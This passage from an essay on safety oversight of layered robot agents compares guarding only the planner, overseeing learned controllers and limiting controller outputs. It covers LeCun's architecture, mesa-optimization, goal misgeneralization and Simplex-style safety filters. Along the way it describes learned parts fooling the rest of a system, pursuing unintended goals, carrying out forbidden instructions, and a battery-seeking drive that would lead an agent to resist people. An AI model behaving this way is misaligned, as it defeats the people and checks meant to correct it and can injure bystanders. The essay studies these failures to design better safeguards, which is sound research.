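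The 2022 paper mentions safety guardrails only briefly, as terms in the intrinsic cost. LeCun has since given them a much larger role. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he calls for systems that are "controllable and safe by design", and contrasts this with making language models safe by fine-tuning. In 2025, according to Crest Africa, he proposed hardwiring AI systems so that they can pursue only objectives people give them, "subject to guardrails" such as "don't run people over". Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he expects such systems to be safe by construction and compares the risk to that of flying.

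The 2022 formula describes a penalty, which a large enough benefit can outweigh, although "subject to" suggests a constraint that no benefit can override. If passing close to the child cost 0.5 instead of 10, the direct route would cost 5.5 and the robot would take it. The robot would also take that route if the configurator left the term unchanged but set its weight close to zero. LeCun recognises part of this problem, and warns that elaborate adjustments to the intrinsic cost could make the agent's drives, including its guardrails, hard to control. But he calls the configurator the "most mysterious" module and leaves open how it would learn to break a task into subgoals, so overseeing only the top of this agent would mean relying heavily on its least specified component.

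### Who writes the guardrails?

Deciding what to put in the intrinsic cost is a harder problem. Steve Byrnes argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that nobody knows how to write one that would make a highly capable agent controllable or kind. Some of the drives LeCun suggests would make an agent harder to control. For example, an agent that avoids a low battery has a reason to stop people from leaving it uncharged.

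LeCun also suggests drives such as finding human pain unpleasant, without saying how to build them. Byrnes considers one possible method, in which people rate video frames for whether someone nearby is happy or in pain, a network learns to predict the ratings, and engineers freeze that network inside the intrinsic cost. The network must then judge situations unlike those people rated, and the critic must predict costs for plans unlike those the agent has tried. The planner makes both problems worse because it searches for plans with low predicted costs, which can include plans that the network or the critic is wrong about. In a kitchen, a guardrail that judges closeness from camera images might give its best score when the arm blocks the camera. Freezing the guardrail prevents it from drifting but doesn't correct errors it already makes.

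Byrnes anticipates the reply that every module in a vision paper is sketchy. He answers that an agent's motivations are more important than the other details, and that researchers should settle them before building the rest. His argument applies most strongly to systems that can invent new technology or deceive people. For a robot that clears tables, a penalty on the measured distance to a person is much easier to write than a drive towards kindness. In both cases he is arguing about the top layer, so someone who would oversee only the planner can accept his whole argument and conclude that the top layer is what needs work.

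The layers complicate that conclusion. When LeCun's agent plans at two levels, the upper level's "actions" are conditions for the lower level to satisfy, such as the glass being in the sink by a certain time. The lower level then searches for movements that minimise the cost of missing those conditions. Higher levels leave out detail so that they can predict further ahead, as LeCun and Manyika discuss. An upper level might drop the distance between a glass and a child's ear, and a guardrail cannot respond to something its level doesn't represent. The lower level's cost must also include the distance penalty, and someone has to check that it does.

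### Copying the planner into a fast policy

Planning every movement this way is slow. LeCun's agent also has only one world model, which it can use for only one task at a time. His solution is to train a policy, A, to act without planning. He calls acting in this way Mode-1, and compares the two modes to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast and slow thinking. The agent first plans in Mode-2 and records the best actions it finds. Training then adjusts the policy's parameters to minimise

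D(ǎ[t], A(s[t]))

where ǎ[t] is the action that planning chose at time t, A(s[t]) is the action the policy would take in the same state, and D is a measure of the difference between them. If planning chose a hand speed of 0.4 metres a second and the policy produced 0.5, a squared-difference measure would give 0.01. Training reduces such differences across the recorded steps. In *A Path Towards Human-Level AI* (2022), a set of slides, LeCun calls this "compiling" Mode-2 into Mode-1. An agent can have several compiled policies running at once, each for its own set of tasks.

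The strongest technical case for overseeing only the planner involves a low-level policy that copies the planner's actions. The planner chose those actions using a cost function that included the guardrail about the child, so the policy should keep away from the child too. The policy doesn't need its own goals or guardrails because the actions it copies already reflect the planner's.

### What the copy leaves behind

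However, the guardrail does not constrain the policy when it acts, since Mode-1, as LeCun describes it, chooses actions without using the world model or the cost. The cost module still rates each state the robot reaches and stores the rating. If the glass narrowly missed the child's head, that record could help train the critic, but it would come too late to prevent the near miss.

Safety in Mode-1 therefore depends on how good the copy is, and D may not measure the differences that matter. If the planned path passes 30 centimetres from the child, a squared-difference measure rates a copy that passes at 20 centimetres the same as one that passes at 40, although the guardrail would have treated them very differently. Copying errors can also build up, as they do when robots imitate human demonstrations.

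Correcting the planner doesn't automatically correct the learned policy. If the owner doubles the distance that the guardrail requires, the planner will use the new distance the next time it plans, but the policy will keep using the old one until someone retrains it. This counts against the view that correcting the planner is enough.

LeCun's design already has the components needed to evaluate the cost of the policy's actions before the agent takes them. The agent could use the policy's action as a first guess and plan from there, which LeCun suggests as a way to speed up planning. It could also predict one step ahead and reject an action whose predicted cost is too high. LeCun includes such a prediction as an option in Mode-1, but uses it to correct the world model once the real outcome is known. Either approach would use some of the time that the fast policy was meant to save, and would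 occupy the agent's only world model.

The inheritance argument also covers only controllers copied from a safe planner. LeCun himself notes that a Mode-1 policy can instead be trained to reproduce an expert teacher's actions, and today's robots are closer to that. π0.7 and Figure's System 0 learned largely from people, and RECAP rewards its controllers for speed. None of these controllers learned its movements from a planner minimising a cost that included a guardrail, so they had no guardrail to inherit.

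### Can the planner take over in time?

A defender can answer that Mode-1 is for routine work. When something unfamiliar happens, the planner resumes control and the guardrail applies again. People seem to do this when they drive a familiar road while thinking about something else, and start paying attention when a ball rolls into the street.

For a safe handover, something has to detect that the situation is unfamiliar while the policy is in charge. The world model is the natural candidate, because its predictions can be compared with what happens. But if the planner is using the only world model to work out how the plates fit in the dishwasher, that model isn't available to monitor the glass. The agent also needs to recognise when its own predictions are unreliable. In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun says that humans can do this and that future AI systems will, or should, be able to, though he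 is explaining curiosity rather than handovers.

The planner must also detect trouble early enough to respond. A glass that slips from a hand 80 centimetres above the floor lands in about 0.4 seconds. Planning that begins when the glass slips will probably finish too late, so the planner has to detect the problem while the grip is weakening. Experiments are needed to show whether planners do this in practice.

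Dangerous situations can also be familiar. Suppose the copied policy has cleared the same table a hundred times, with the same child in the same chair, passing 20 centimetres from her head each time. The next trip would not be unusual, so a check for unfamiliar situations would leave the policy in control.

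## The case for overseeing the learned parts themselves

A controller copied from a safe planner can lose the planner's safeguards. The case for overseeing controllers directly starts from the more general problem that making one part of an agent safe does not make the others safe. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls this problem subsystem alignment. Solving it means ensuring that an agent's parts don't work against one another or pursue unintended goals.

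### Subgoals, pointers and search

Demski and Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give three reasons why anyone would end up with such an agent.

One is subgoals. Dividing a task may be the only efficient way to do it, but a part that works on one piece can ignore the rest. Their example is an agent that builds houses. It should not create a sub-agent whose only goal is to build stairs, because that sub-agent would have no reason to leave room for the bedrooms. The sub-agent's goal should be to build stairs only as part of a house. But if it had the full goal of building a house, it would be a second house-builder inside the first, and the problem would be no smaller. The carrying controller raises the same difficulty. Ideally it would move the glass in a way that suits a family at the table, but a controller with all the planner's information about the family would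 be a second planner.

Another reason to oversee learned parts is that they rely on pointers, or indirect references, to the goal. A part can't hold the whole goal, so designers give it something simpler, such as a measurement that usually goes along with success. Demski and Garrabrant ask how to make a subsystem do a job rather than convince the rest of the system that it is doing the job. Suppose the carrying controller is rewarded whenever a camera registers the glass in the sink. Training would then reward it just as much for leaving the glass on the edge of the counter, at a spot where it looks to the camera as if it is in the sink.

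The last reason is that, for a hard enough problem, training may produce something that is itself pursuing an objective. Training searches through possible settings of a network's parameters, which lets people find a good controller even when they can't write one by hand.

These problems get worse if the parts differ greatly in ability. Demski and Garrabrant want designs to be robust to relative scale, meaning that safety shouldn't depend on the parts being about equally capable. They imagine an agent in which one part forms beliefs and another uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the second part becomes much more capable, it may fool the first instead of improving anything. They admit that treating these parts as separate agents with their own goals isn't very realistic. Still, an agent whose controller improves every month under a planner that never changes is moving towards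 the imbalance they describe. Human experts already found π*0.6's T-shirt folding hard to correct once it approached their speed.

### Why learned parts are harder than designed ones

Demski and Garrabrant think subsystem alignment may not be very difficult for parts that people design completely, or for subgoals that an agent sets explicitly. Someone who writes a balancing routine line by line decides what it responds to. Figure gave up that detailed control when it replaced its hand-written balancing code with a trained network.

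With a learned part, the developer chooses the training task and keeps whatever does well on it. This creates two chances for error instead of one. The training objective may not match what people want, and the learned part may end up with an objective that differs from the training objective. For example, a search for a good pizza-maker might find a system whose objective is kneading dough. Such differences are likely because the learned part has to simplify the problem, so its objective will tend to be a useful shortcut. The shortcut must have worked in training to be selected, but it may stop working elsewhere.

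Testing closes only part of this gap. Demski and Garrabrant imagine searching for a program that always prints 1, when a single 0 would be a catastrophe and nobody can understand the code. Some programs print 1 for a very long time before their first 0, and the longest such wait among programs of a given length grows with that length faster than any computable function. So no feasible amount of testing could show that an arbitrary program will never print a 0.

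That is a worst case, and a controller trained on recordings of people carrying glasses is not an arbitrary program. For the robot, the milder practical lesson is that a thousand safe trips to the sink are good evidence about similar trips but much weaker evidence about trips in a kitchen with a different layout. Demski and Garrabrant present their work as the study of a basic puzzle and mostly avoid linking it directly to specific failures. They also don't conclude that every part needs a watcher. An agent could instead avoid creating intelligent subsystems, or keep them weak, contained or aligned.

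### Mesa-optimizers and the red door

A companion paper gives the search problem more exact terms. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because the search for a good shape happened in the head of the person who designed it. They then distinguish:

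- the base optimizer, which is the training algorithm
- the base objective, which the training algorithm uses to choose between possible models, such as expected reward
- the mesa-optimizer, a trained model that is itself an optimizer
- the mesa-objective, which the mesa-optimizer uses to choose between its own possible outputs
- the behavioural objective, which is whatever the system's behaviour appears to pursue

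Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever objective happened to produce good results in training. Outer alignment means matching the base objective to what people want, and inner alignment means matching the mesa-objective to the base objective.

A model is pseudo-aligned if its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not in every situation it may meet later. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. Two objectives fit its training equally well:

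O_base = 1 if the agent reaches a door, otherwise 0

O_alt = 1 if the agent reaches something red, otherwise 0

In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent goes to a door if it learned O_base. If it learned O_alt, it goes efficiently to a red object, so its navigation skill has carried over to the new maze but the intended goal has not.

The carrying controller could go wrong in the same way. If every sink in its training data was stainless steel, it might have learned to put glasses down on shiny metal. In a kitchen with a white ceramic sink and a steel hob, it might then carry the glass smoothly to the hob, even though the planner had correctly specified the sink.

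### What the argument needs before it applies to a controller

Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" to mean a neural network that runs an optimization process. "Mesa", which they take from the Greek for "below", describes the network's relation to the training algorithm that produced it. They warn against reading the term as a name for a subsystem or subagent within a larger agent. A planner is above a controller in a different sense, because it sends the controller commands. Receiving those commands does not make the controller a mesa-optimizer, and a learned planner could be one too.

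Applying the argument to the carrying controller therefore requires several further claims. A training algorithm clearly selected the controller, but it is much less certain that the controller searches among options using an objective of its own. A small network like Figure's System 0 may simply turn sensor readings into motor commands without comparing alternatives. The lower level of LeCun's proposed agent would search for movements that minimize an objective, but engineers would have built in that search and would know the objective. The controller's objective must also differ from the intended one in situations the robot will actually meet, and the controller must be able to do harm when that happens, as one moving an arm near a child easily could.

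Hubinger and colleagues say that researchers understand the conditions that produce mesa-optimizers very poorly, and that it might be possible to prevent them altogether. Researchers also disagree about whether internal search is the right test of agency. But the case for overseeing a controller doesn't depend on internal search. A controller that reliably puts glasses on the hob needs correcting whether it searches for shiny metal or just reacts to it. The difference would affect how it is likely to behave in unfamiliar situations, where a mesa-optimizer is more likely to keep pursuing its objective coherently, while a controller that only reacts may behave less predictably.

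### How hierarchical training can build the gap in

Pseudo-alignment arises by accident during training, but some methods for training hierarchies deliberately give the lower level a different objective. For example, under the feudal rule that Dayan and Hinton call reward hiding, a sub-manager earns a reward for completing its task, whether or not this serves the larger goal. If it fails the task, it earns nothing, even if its actions happen to achieve what the manager ultimately wanted.

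There are good reasons for this. Sub-managers can learn to reach subgoals even when the manager was wrong to set them, so the lower levels can become competent before the system has ever achieved its main goal. Dayan and Hinton also hide the manager's own task from the sub-manager. They acknowledge that a sub-manager that knew the task could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager. But if every level knew it, each would face a problem as large as the whole, as in the stair-builder's dilemma.

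A small calculation shows the cost. Suppose the controller, or worker, earns a reward of 1 when the glass reaches the sink, and each step of delay multiplies the value of that reward by a discount of 0.95. It has two routes:

- 8 steps, knocking over a vase: 0.95⁸ = 0.66
- 12 steps, going around the vase: 0.95¹² = 0.54

Training will favour the shorter route, however much the household valued the vase. The worker has completed the task its manager set, so breaking the vase can lower only the manager's reward.

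A manager that is still learning could adapt, for example by setting an extra subgoal on the far side of the table so that the worker never goes near the vase. But this can work only if the manager's reward includes the vase and its description of the room includes where the vase stands. If the manager receives only "glass in sink", it can't learn to keep the worker away from the vase.

Researchers who work on safe hierarchical learning have run into the same problem. Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, start from a system whose lower level is rewarded only for closeness to its subgoal. They first train the upper level to choose safe subgoals. They then point out that the lower level can still break safety constraints on the way to a safe subgoal, for instance when a mobile robot accelerates too hard. Their method, ITES,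 therefore adds a safety term to the lower level's training loss, which the training algorithm tries to minimise:

L = −Q(s, a, g) − β × safety(s, g)

Q is the controller's expected reward for taking action a in state s with subgoal g, and β sets the weight of safety. To estimate safety, ITES uses a learned world model to simulate the controller's next few steps, with the number of steps chosen at random. Another network then estimates the probability that the simulated state is safe.

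The upper level also needed more than a list of safe places. In the researchers' experiments, it could learn to choose subgoals that were safe in themselves but lay behind an obstacle, where the controller could not easily reach them. To discourage this, the researchers added an estimate of each subgoal's future safety cost.

On long navigation and manipulation tasks, ITES succeeded more often than earlier safe-learning methods and consistently kept safety violations within the set limit. This is good evidence that a lower level can itself learn to act safely. But the limit still allows some violations in each attempt, which may be acceptable if they result in scraped furniture but not if they result in an injured child.

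### Letting the worker see some of the environment's reward

FeUdal Networks relax reward hiding. Vezhnevets and colleagues train the Worker to maximise

R + α × R_I

where R is the reward from the environment, R_I is the reward for following the Manager's goals, and α sets how much obedience counts. Their R_I rewards movement in the right direction at every step, but the vase example shows the effect well enough with a single reward on arrival.

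Suppose the environment gives a penalty of 1 when the vase falls, which happens on the fourth step of the short route. The discounted penalty is 0.95⁴ = 0.81. With α at 1, the short route is now worth 0.66 − 0.81 = −0.15 and the long one is still worth 0.54, so training favours going around the vase. With α at 10, the short route is worth 6.63 − 0.81 = 5.82 and the long one 5.40, so training favours the short route, and the vase falls. Someone has to choose α, and a value high enough to make the Worker follow its instructions may also train it to accept damage along the way.

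The Worker and the Manager can also use different discounts, which Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest would let the Worker focus on immediate rewards while the Manager gives more weight to later ones. If the controller spills water and someone slips on it 100 steps later, a Worker with a discount of 0.95 gives that fall 0.6% of its full weight, and a Manager with a discount of 0.99 gives it 37%. None of this helps if R doesn't account for vases and wet floors. The researchers tested FeUdal Networks mainly on video games, where R was the score.

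### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

The argument so far has rested on hypothetical examples. The experimental evidence concerns goal misgeneralization, in which a trained policy remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. This definition depends only on behaviour, so it applies whether or not the policy performs a search internally.

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The researchers counted this separately from failures of capability, in which the agent died or got stuck. Placing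 the coin at random in some of the training levels made the wrong goal less likely. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that it was enough to vary the coin's position within the last 20% of the level.

A success rate can hide this failure. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but it did not seek out the coin and probably picked up most of those coins because they lay in its way. A baseline agent collected the coin in 55.50% of levels, and the standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

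Ordinary training contributes to the problem because it maximises average reward. If the coin is out of place in one level in a thousand, an agent that runs to the wall loses at most 0.1% of its average reward, so training may never correct the behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training on regret instead, which is the difference between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. Minimising the worst expected regret gives the rare level as much importance as any other. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the worst expected regret. In grid-world tests, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on randomised levels, although they didn't always find the policy that minimises the worst expected regret.

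Controllers that keep learning also raise the question of what happens to an old goal when training moves on to a new one. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes, most of them on one target and then another. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. Training had not taught the agents to choose between objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. The researchers scored each object using some of an agent's choices, and these scores predicted which object the agent would favour in other pairs about 90% of the time.

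Agents were still somewhat attracted to features of the first target after the second stage, even when the second target didn't share them. If the two targets did share a feature, agents valued the new target's other feature less than they would have otherwise. Retraining a controller for a new kitchen could therefore leave an old goal partly in place. These were small networks in toy mazes, so the size of the effect in a real robot is unknown. The researchers built a simple model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history, and a similar tool would help anyone who had to approve an update.

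### Robots that carry out the wrong task

Vision-language-action models offer a closer test, because they can receive a planner's command in the same form as a person's instruction. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave these models new instructions that they could carry out in scenes from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks. The models often did the task they had been trained on in that scene instead.

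| Model | Completed the new task | Completed the old task instead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The last two are predecessors of π0.7. π0.5 completed 51.7% of the standard LIBERO tasks with no instruction, compared with 96.9% with one. The scene alone often triggered the familiar behaviour. In one group of tests, removing the object the models had been trained on raised their average success at the new instruction from 20% to 40%.

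Language does have some influence, but not always the right one. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, changed the instruction or the layout in 381 trials of π0.5 and labelled what the robot did. In 69% of trials it followed a behaviour from its training, usually the one for the original task. It followed the changed requirement, at least approximately, in 27%, and its movements became incoherent in only 4%. In nine trials the researchers swapped two objects and also shifted one of them. Each time, the robot's hand-eye coordination worked well and it adjusted its reach to follow the shifted object, but that was the wrong object.

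Chen and colleagues trace this to the demonstrations. If every demonstration of "put the bowl on the plate" shows nearly the same movement, a model can fit the data equally well by locating the bowl or by treating the instruction as a label for that movement. They address this by adding demonstrations in which the same instruction calls for a different movement because the scene is visibly different. On a real robot arm, with 400 demonstrations in each case, this raised success with objects in new positions from 3 to 35 out of 40.

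Prohibitions may be harder still. In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) gave the model OpenVLA instructions such as "do not put the bowl on the stove". In simulation, it carried out the forbidden task in 95 of 120 attempts (79%) and stalled in the rest. That rate was not detectably different from its 78% completion rate on ordinary instructions. A detector trained on the network's early layers identified with perfect accuracy which instructions contained "not", but the word didn't change which task the robot performed. Common failure detectors rarely raised an alarm, since the robot was successfully completing a task, even though it was the forbidden one.

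Srivastava and Aqlan call this goal misgeneralization. It could equally be a gap in language ability, because none of the model's fine-tuning instructions contained a negation. They tested one model in one scene, using harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones.

Other robot failures are clearly failures of ability. In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested such models on 50 simulated tasks and found that in unfamiliar situations the models often had sensible intentions but carried them out badly. A robot that reaches for the correct glass and drops it needs better motor skills rather than a better goal.

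These experiments show that a correct command does not guarantee the correct action, which is what matters for a planner, although none of them put a separate planner above the controller. The results are worst for models fine-tuned on a narrow set of tasks, as a company might do for a robot that only clears tables. Newer models such as π0.7 seem less prone to the problem.

### Is this just a badly specified reward?

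A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that controllers have goals. The sceptic would argue that the worker in the vase example did what its reward encouraged. The engineers left the vase out of the reward, so they should add it, and they don't need to look for hidden aims in a carrying controller.

This explains the vase, a failure of outer alignment, but not CoinRun, where the agent received a reward if and only if it collected the coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses CoinRun to distinguish goal misspecification, in which the training objective is wrong, from goal misgeneralization, which can happen even when the objective is perfect. A system can have both problems.

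The sceptic can reply that the training levels are part of the specification too. While the coin was always by the wall, the levels didn't show whether the agent should head for the coin or the wall. Moving the coin removed the ambiguity, much as the added demonstrations did for the robot arm. Better training fixed both problems, and nobody had to decide whether the policy had an inner goal.

I think — the reply has force, but it changes the diagnosis more than the conclusion.

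## The case for limiting what a controller can do

A check outside a controller can stop a bad movement whether the fault comes from an inner goal, the training data or a weak grip. Nobody has to understand or trust the controller if something else limits what it can output, how long it runs and what information it receives. Some monitors try to predict whether a controller will fail, but an output limit needs only a rule for which outputs must not reach the motors.

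### Narrow channels and short jobs

People argued about this in the replies to *Subsystem Alignment* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), a forum post on the problem of parts that work against the rest of an agent. A commenter called nostalgebraist, who builds machine-learning models at work, agreed that such models often optimise something slightly different from what their builders want. But the commenter argued that the damage is usually easy to limit, because a model can affect the world only through its output channel, and engineers can restrict that channel from outside. One of nostalgebraist's models only chose which items to show a user. The commenter argued that not much could go wrong even if a superhuman intelligence replaced this model, as long as the output channel stayed the same.

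Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the post assumed that every part has long-term goals, which would make the parts compete. A part could instead pursue its subgoal for a limited time, with a restricted set of actions, or using only normal strategies. When Shah writes a post, he just aims to write a good one, without rechecking every word, but he suggests that he might judge an unfamiliar strategy by his overall goals before using it. In the kitchen, the planner could give the carrying controller 20 seconds and a few familiar grips, and take back control if the job needs anything else.

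David Manheim replied to nostalgebraist that designers can't pass the full objective down to a part, however sophisticated or simple the part is. If they can't give it enough information to solve the problem, restricting its output won't supply the rest.

These positions are largely compatible. A bounded part may do its job badly, as Manheim says, and this may do little harm, as nostalgebraist says. The harm depends on the worst output the channel permits. A model that picks the wrong items for a page makes the page dull, but a controller that sets the joints of a strong robot arm can injure a child while staying within its channel. Engineers therefore have to make a robot's channel much narrower than the hardware allows.

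In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues for picturing superintelligence as a collection of bounded AI services rather than as the mind of one rational agent. Sotala (2020) defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A service can still be very capable. Superintelligent translation would count as one, although it would require detailed knowledge of history, science and engineering.

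One call to the carrying controller fits this definition because it involves one glass, one arm and a time limit. Sotala also counts reinforcement-learning agents that work in separate episodes. But limiting each episode doesn't limit what a controller learns across many of them. Each of RECAP's espresso attempts had a time limit, but the recordings were still used to train the next version of the controller.

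### Switching to a simpler controller

Engineers have several ways to narrow a robot's output channel while it runs. One is the Simplex architecture, which pairs a high-performance controller that nobody has verified with a simple one that somebody has. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, describe how it works with a neural network as the unverified controller:

1. The learned controller proposes an action.
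2. A decision module works out where that action would take the system one time step later.
3. If the simple controller could still keep the system safe from there, the action goes ahead.
4. If not, the simple controller takes over.

The simple controller's recoverable region is the set of states from which it can guarantee safety. In one simulation, a small rover drives between obstacles, and the simple controller begins by braking as hard as it can. At speed v, with maximum deceleration a, the rover needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, with a maximum deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared, it needs 0.20 metres. A safety distance of 0.20 metres and an allowance of 0.01 metres for blind spots between sensors bring the total to 0.41 metres. At full speed, the decision module therefore switches to the simple controller if the next step would bring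 the rover closer than that to an obstacle.

The guarantee comes from the decision module and the simple controller, which are small enough to verify, so no one needs to know how the neural network chose its action.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built the arrangement on real hardware, including a pendulum that a motor must keep balanced upright. They summarise the pendulum's angles and speeds in one number, xᵀPx, which is near 0 when the pole is steady and near 1 when the simple controller is about to become unable to save it. A monitor checks this number every 2 milliseconds, switches to the simple controller when it reaches 1, and returns control to the neural network once it falls below 0.1. When someone pushed the pole hard, the network drove it towards instability, and the simple controller took over and steadied it.

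Nesti and colleagues also ran the network in a separate virtual machine from the monitor and the simple controller, so a software attack on the network's side shouldn't disable the safeguard. The monitor also checks that the network's outputs arrive on time.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the switching rule the key challenge in Simplex, because designers must clearly separate safe states from unsafe ones. They also need a fallback that is safe wherever it takes over. Phan and colleagues' other example is an artificial pancreas, whose fallback can only switch off the insulin pump. It can't remove insulin the patient has already received, so the decision module must switch to the fallback before an overdose. Braking has a similar weakness as a fallback for a kitchen robot arm. If the arm stops while holding a tilted pan of hot water above a child,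 the water still pours out.

### Removing unsafe actions

Shielding lets a learned controller choose its own actions but blocks the unsafe ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes an algorithm that automatically generates a shield from a simplified model of the environment and a safety rule written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen. The shield can either offer the controller only safe actions or replace an unsafe action after the controller has chosen it.

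A shield must account for what happens after the next move. Suppose engineers divide the space between the glass and the child into 10-centimetre squares and forbid the glass from entering the child's square. The arm can stop, move slowly by one square, or move fast by two, but after a fast move it needs one more square to slow down. If the glass is three squares from the child, a fast move doesn't itself break the rule, but it leaves the glass one square away, and slowing down then carries it into the child's square. The shield must therefore block the fast move at three squares, but can allow it at four.

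The algorithm can find such traps by working backwards. It marks the states that break the rule, then marks every state from which all actions lead to a marked state, and repeats the second step until there are no more to mark. The shield removes any action that leads to a marked state.

According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, a shield doesn't depend on the details of the learning algorithm, and it improved learning in most of the experiments. The main drawback is that someone must supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which situations. Phan and colleagues point out that such shields also need a finite list of states and actions. A real arm moves continuously, so engineers have to divide its movements into squares like those above, and coarse squares can hide a near miss.

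### Slowing down near the boundary

Control barrier functions suit continuous movement better. Engineers choose a function h(x) of the system's state x that is positive when the state is safe, zero at the boundary and negative when it is unsafe. They then require that

dh/dt ≥ −α h(x)

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h is large, so the condition lets the system approach quickly. The permitted speed shrinks as h shrinks, and at the boundary h is not allowed to decrease.

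Suppose the arm must stay at least 0.10 metres from any person. Then h is the distance to the nearest person minus 0.10, so with the child 0.30 metres away, h is 0.20. If α is 2 per second, h may fall by at most 2 × 0.20 = 0.4 metres a second, which is the arm's maximum approach speed if the child is still. At 0.20 metres from the child, the maximum is 0.2 metres a second, and at 0.10 metres the arm may not approach at all. Even if the arm always approached at the maximum speed, it would never come closer than 0.10 metres, because h would decay as 0.20 × e⁻²ᵗ. After one second, the arm would still be about 0.127 metres from the child.

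A filter can apply the condition by choosing the permitted action closest to the one the controller proposed:

minimise ‖u − u_c‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α h(x)

Here u_c is the action the controller proposes and u is the action sent to the motors. If the controller outputs 0.7 metres a second towards the child and 0.3 sideways, the filter reduces the approach speed to 0.4 and does not change the sideways speed, whereas Simplex would have replaced the whole action.

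The child's movement also counts. If she leans towards the arm at 0.3 metres a second, the arm may add only 0.1. If she lunges at 1 metre a second, the arm has to retreat at 0.6, and the guarantee fails if its motors can't do that. Motors also produce forces rather than speeds, so engineers often need a more complex version of the condition that accounts for acceleration. Control barrier functions are still practical enough for fast machines, and *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes their use on an F-16 jet.

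### Limits inside a layered agent

Two recent methods apply safety constraints within a hierarchy. In one, *HMARL-CBF*, Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025) trained simulated cars to share busy roads. The upper level chooses one of five skills for each car: cruise, speed up, slow down, change lane left, or change lane right. The lower level carries out the skill by solving a small optimisation problem at every step, with barrier conditions for other cars, road edges and tollbooths. Each skill has a time limit.

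In the main version, 97% to 99% of cars reached their destinations across five road layouts. The best competing method managed 11% to 85%, depending on the layout. With a lower level that had no barrier conditions, success fell to zero in four layouts and to 14% in the fifth. That replacement also computed its movements differently, so the missing barriers may not explain the whole drop. When the barriers were kept and the upper level picked skills at random, 65% to 94% of cars still arrived. This is fairly strong evidence that the constraints on the lower level account for much of the success.

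Ahmad and colleagues prove that satisfying the barrier conditions guarantees safety, but their success rates fall short of 100%. The barrier conditions use a simplified model of how a car moves, so the proof doesn't cover the simulator's fuller physics engine. Some of the failures may also be cars that got stuck rather than crashed.

The other method is ITES, which checks both the subgoal and the controller's simulated path to it. Gorbov and colleagues tested it on two mazes for a four-legged robot and on an arm that pushes an object. Each step in a danger zone adds 1 penalty point, and each task has a limit on the average total penalty.

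| Simulated task | ITES success | Average cost | Cost limit | Best success by a single-level method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze | 88% | 15.2 | 25 | 38% |
| W-shaped maze | 35% | 183 | 200 | 5% |
| Pushing an object | 42% | 12.8 | 25 | 5% |

Low cost alone would have been a poor measure of success, because several single-level methods achieved it in the C-shaped maze by hardly moving. The limits are also loose. A maze run lasts at most 500 steps, and in the W-shaped maze the robot may spend 200 of them too close to a wall. The averages also hide variation. In the C-shaped maze, the reported figure is 15.2 ± 17.3, and if 17.3 is a standard deviation, some results must have exceeded 25.

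ITES also differs from a filter in that its simulated check changes how the controller trains. The published algorithm has no separate step that blocks an action while the robot runs. The network that estimates danger is also learned. After 30,000 random steps of practice, it recognised only 20% to 30% of the hazardous states in the C-shaped maze, and it needed about 500,000 training steps to become competent. The world model was reliable for only about ten steps ahead. ITES is good evidence that checking both the subgoal and the path helps, but it offers much weaker protection than a verified limit.

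### Where limits fail

Every method here needs someone to state the harm in terms the system can measure. That is easy for distance, speed and force, but hard for rules like "don't frighten the child" or "don't clear a plate that somebody is still using". The controller described earlier had learned wrongly what a sink looks like, so it carried the glass to the hob. It could do this slowly, gently and a metre from the nearest person, and satisfy every limit on speed, force and distance. Engineers can add a rule about glass and hot surfaces once somebody thinks of it, but this is close to Manheim's objection that they are adding pieces of the full objective one at a time without knowing which pieces are missing.

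A strict limit can also forbid part of the job. A robot that must stay at least 0.10 metres from everyone can't hand a child a drink. If engineers relax the distance for handovers, the limit then depends on the system recognising handovers correctly.

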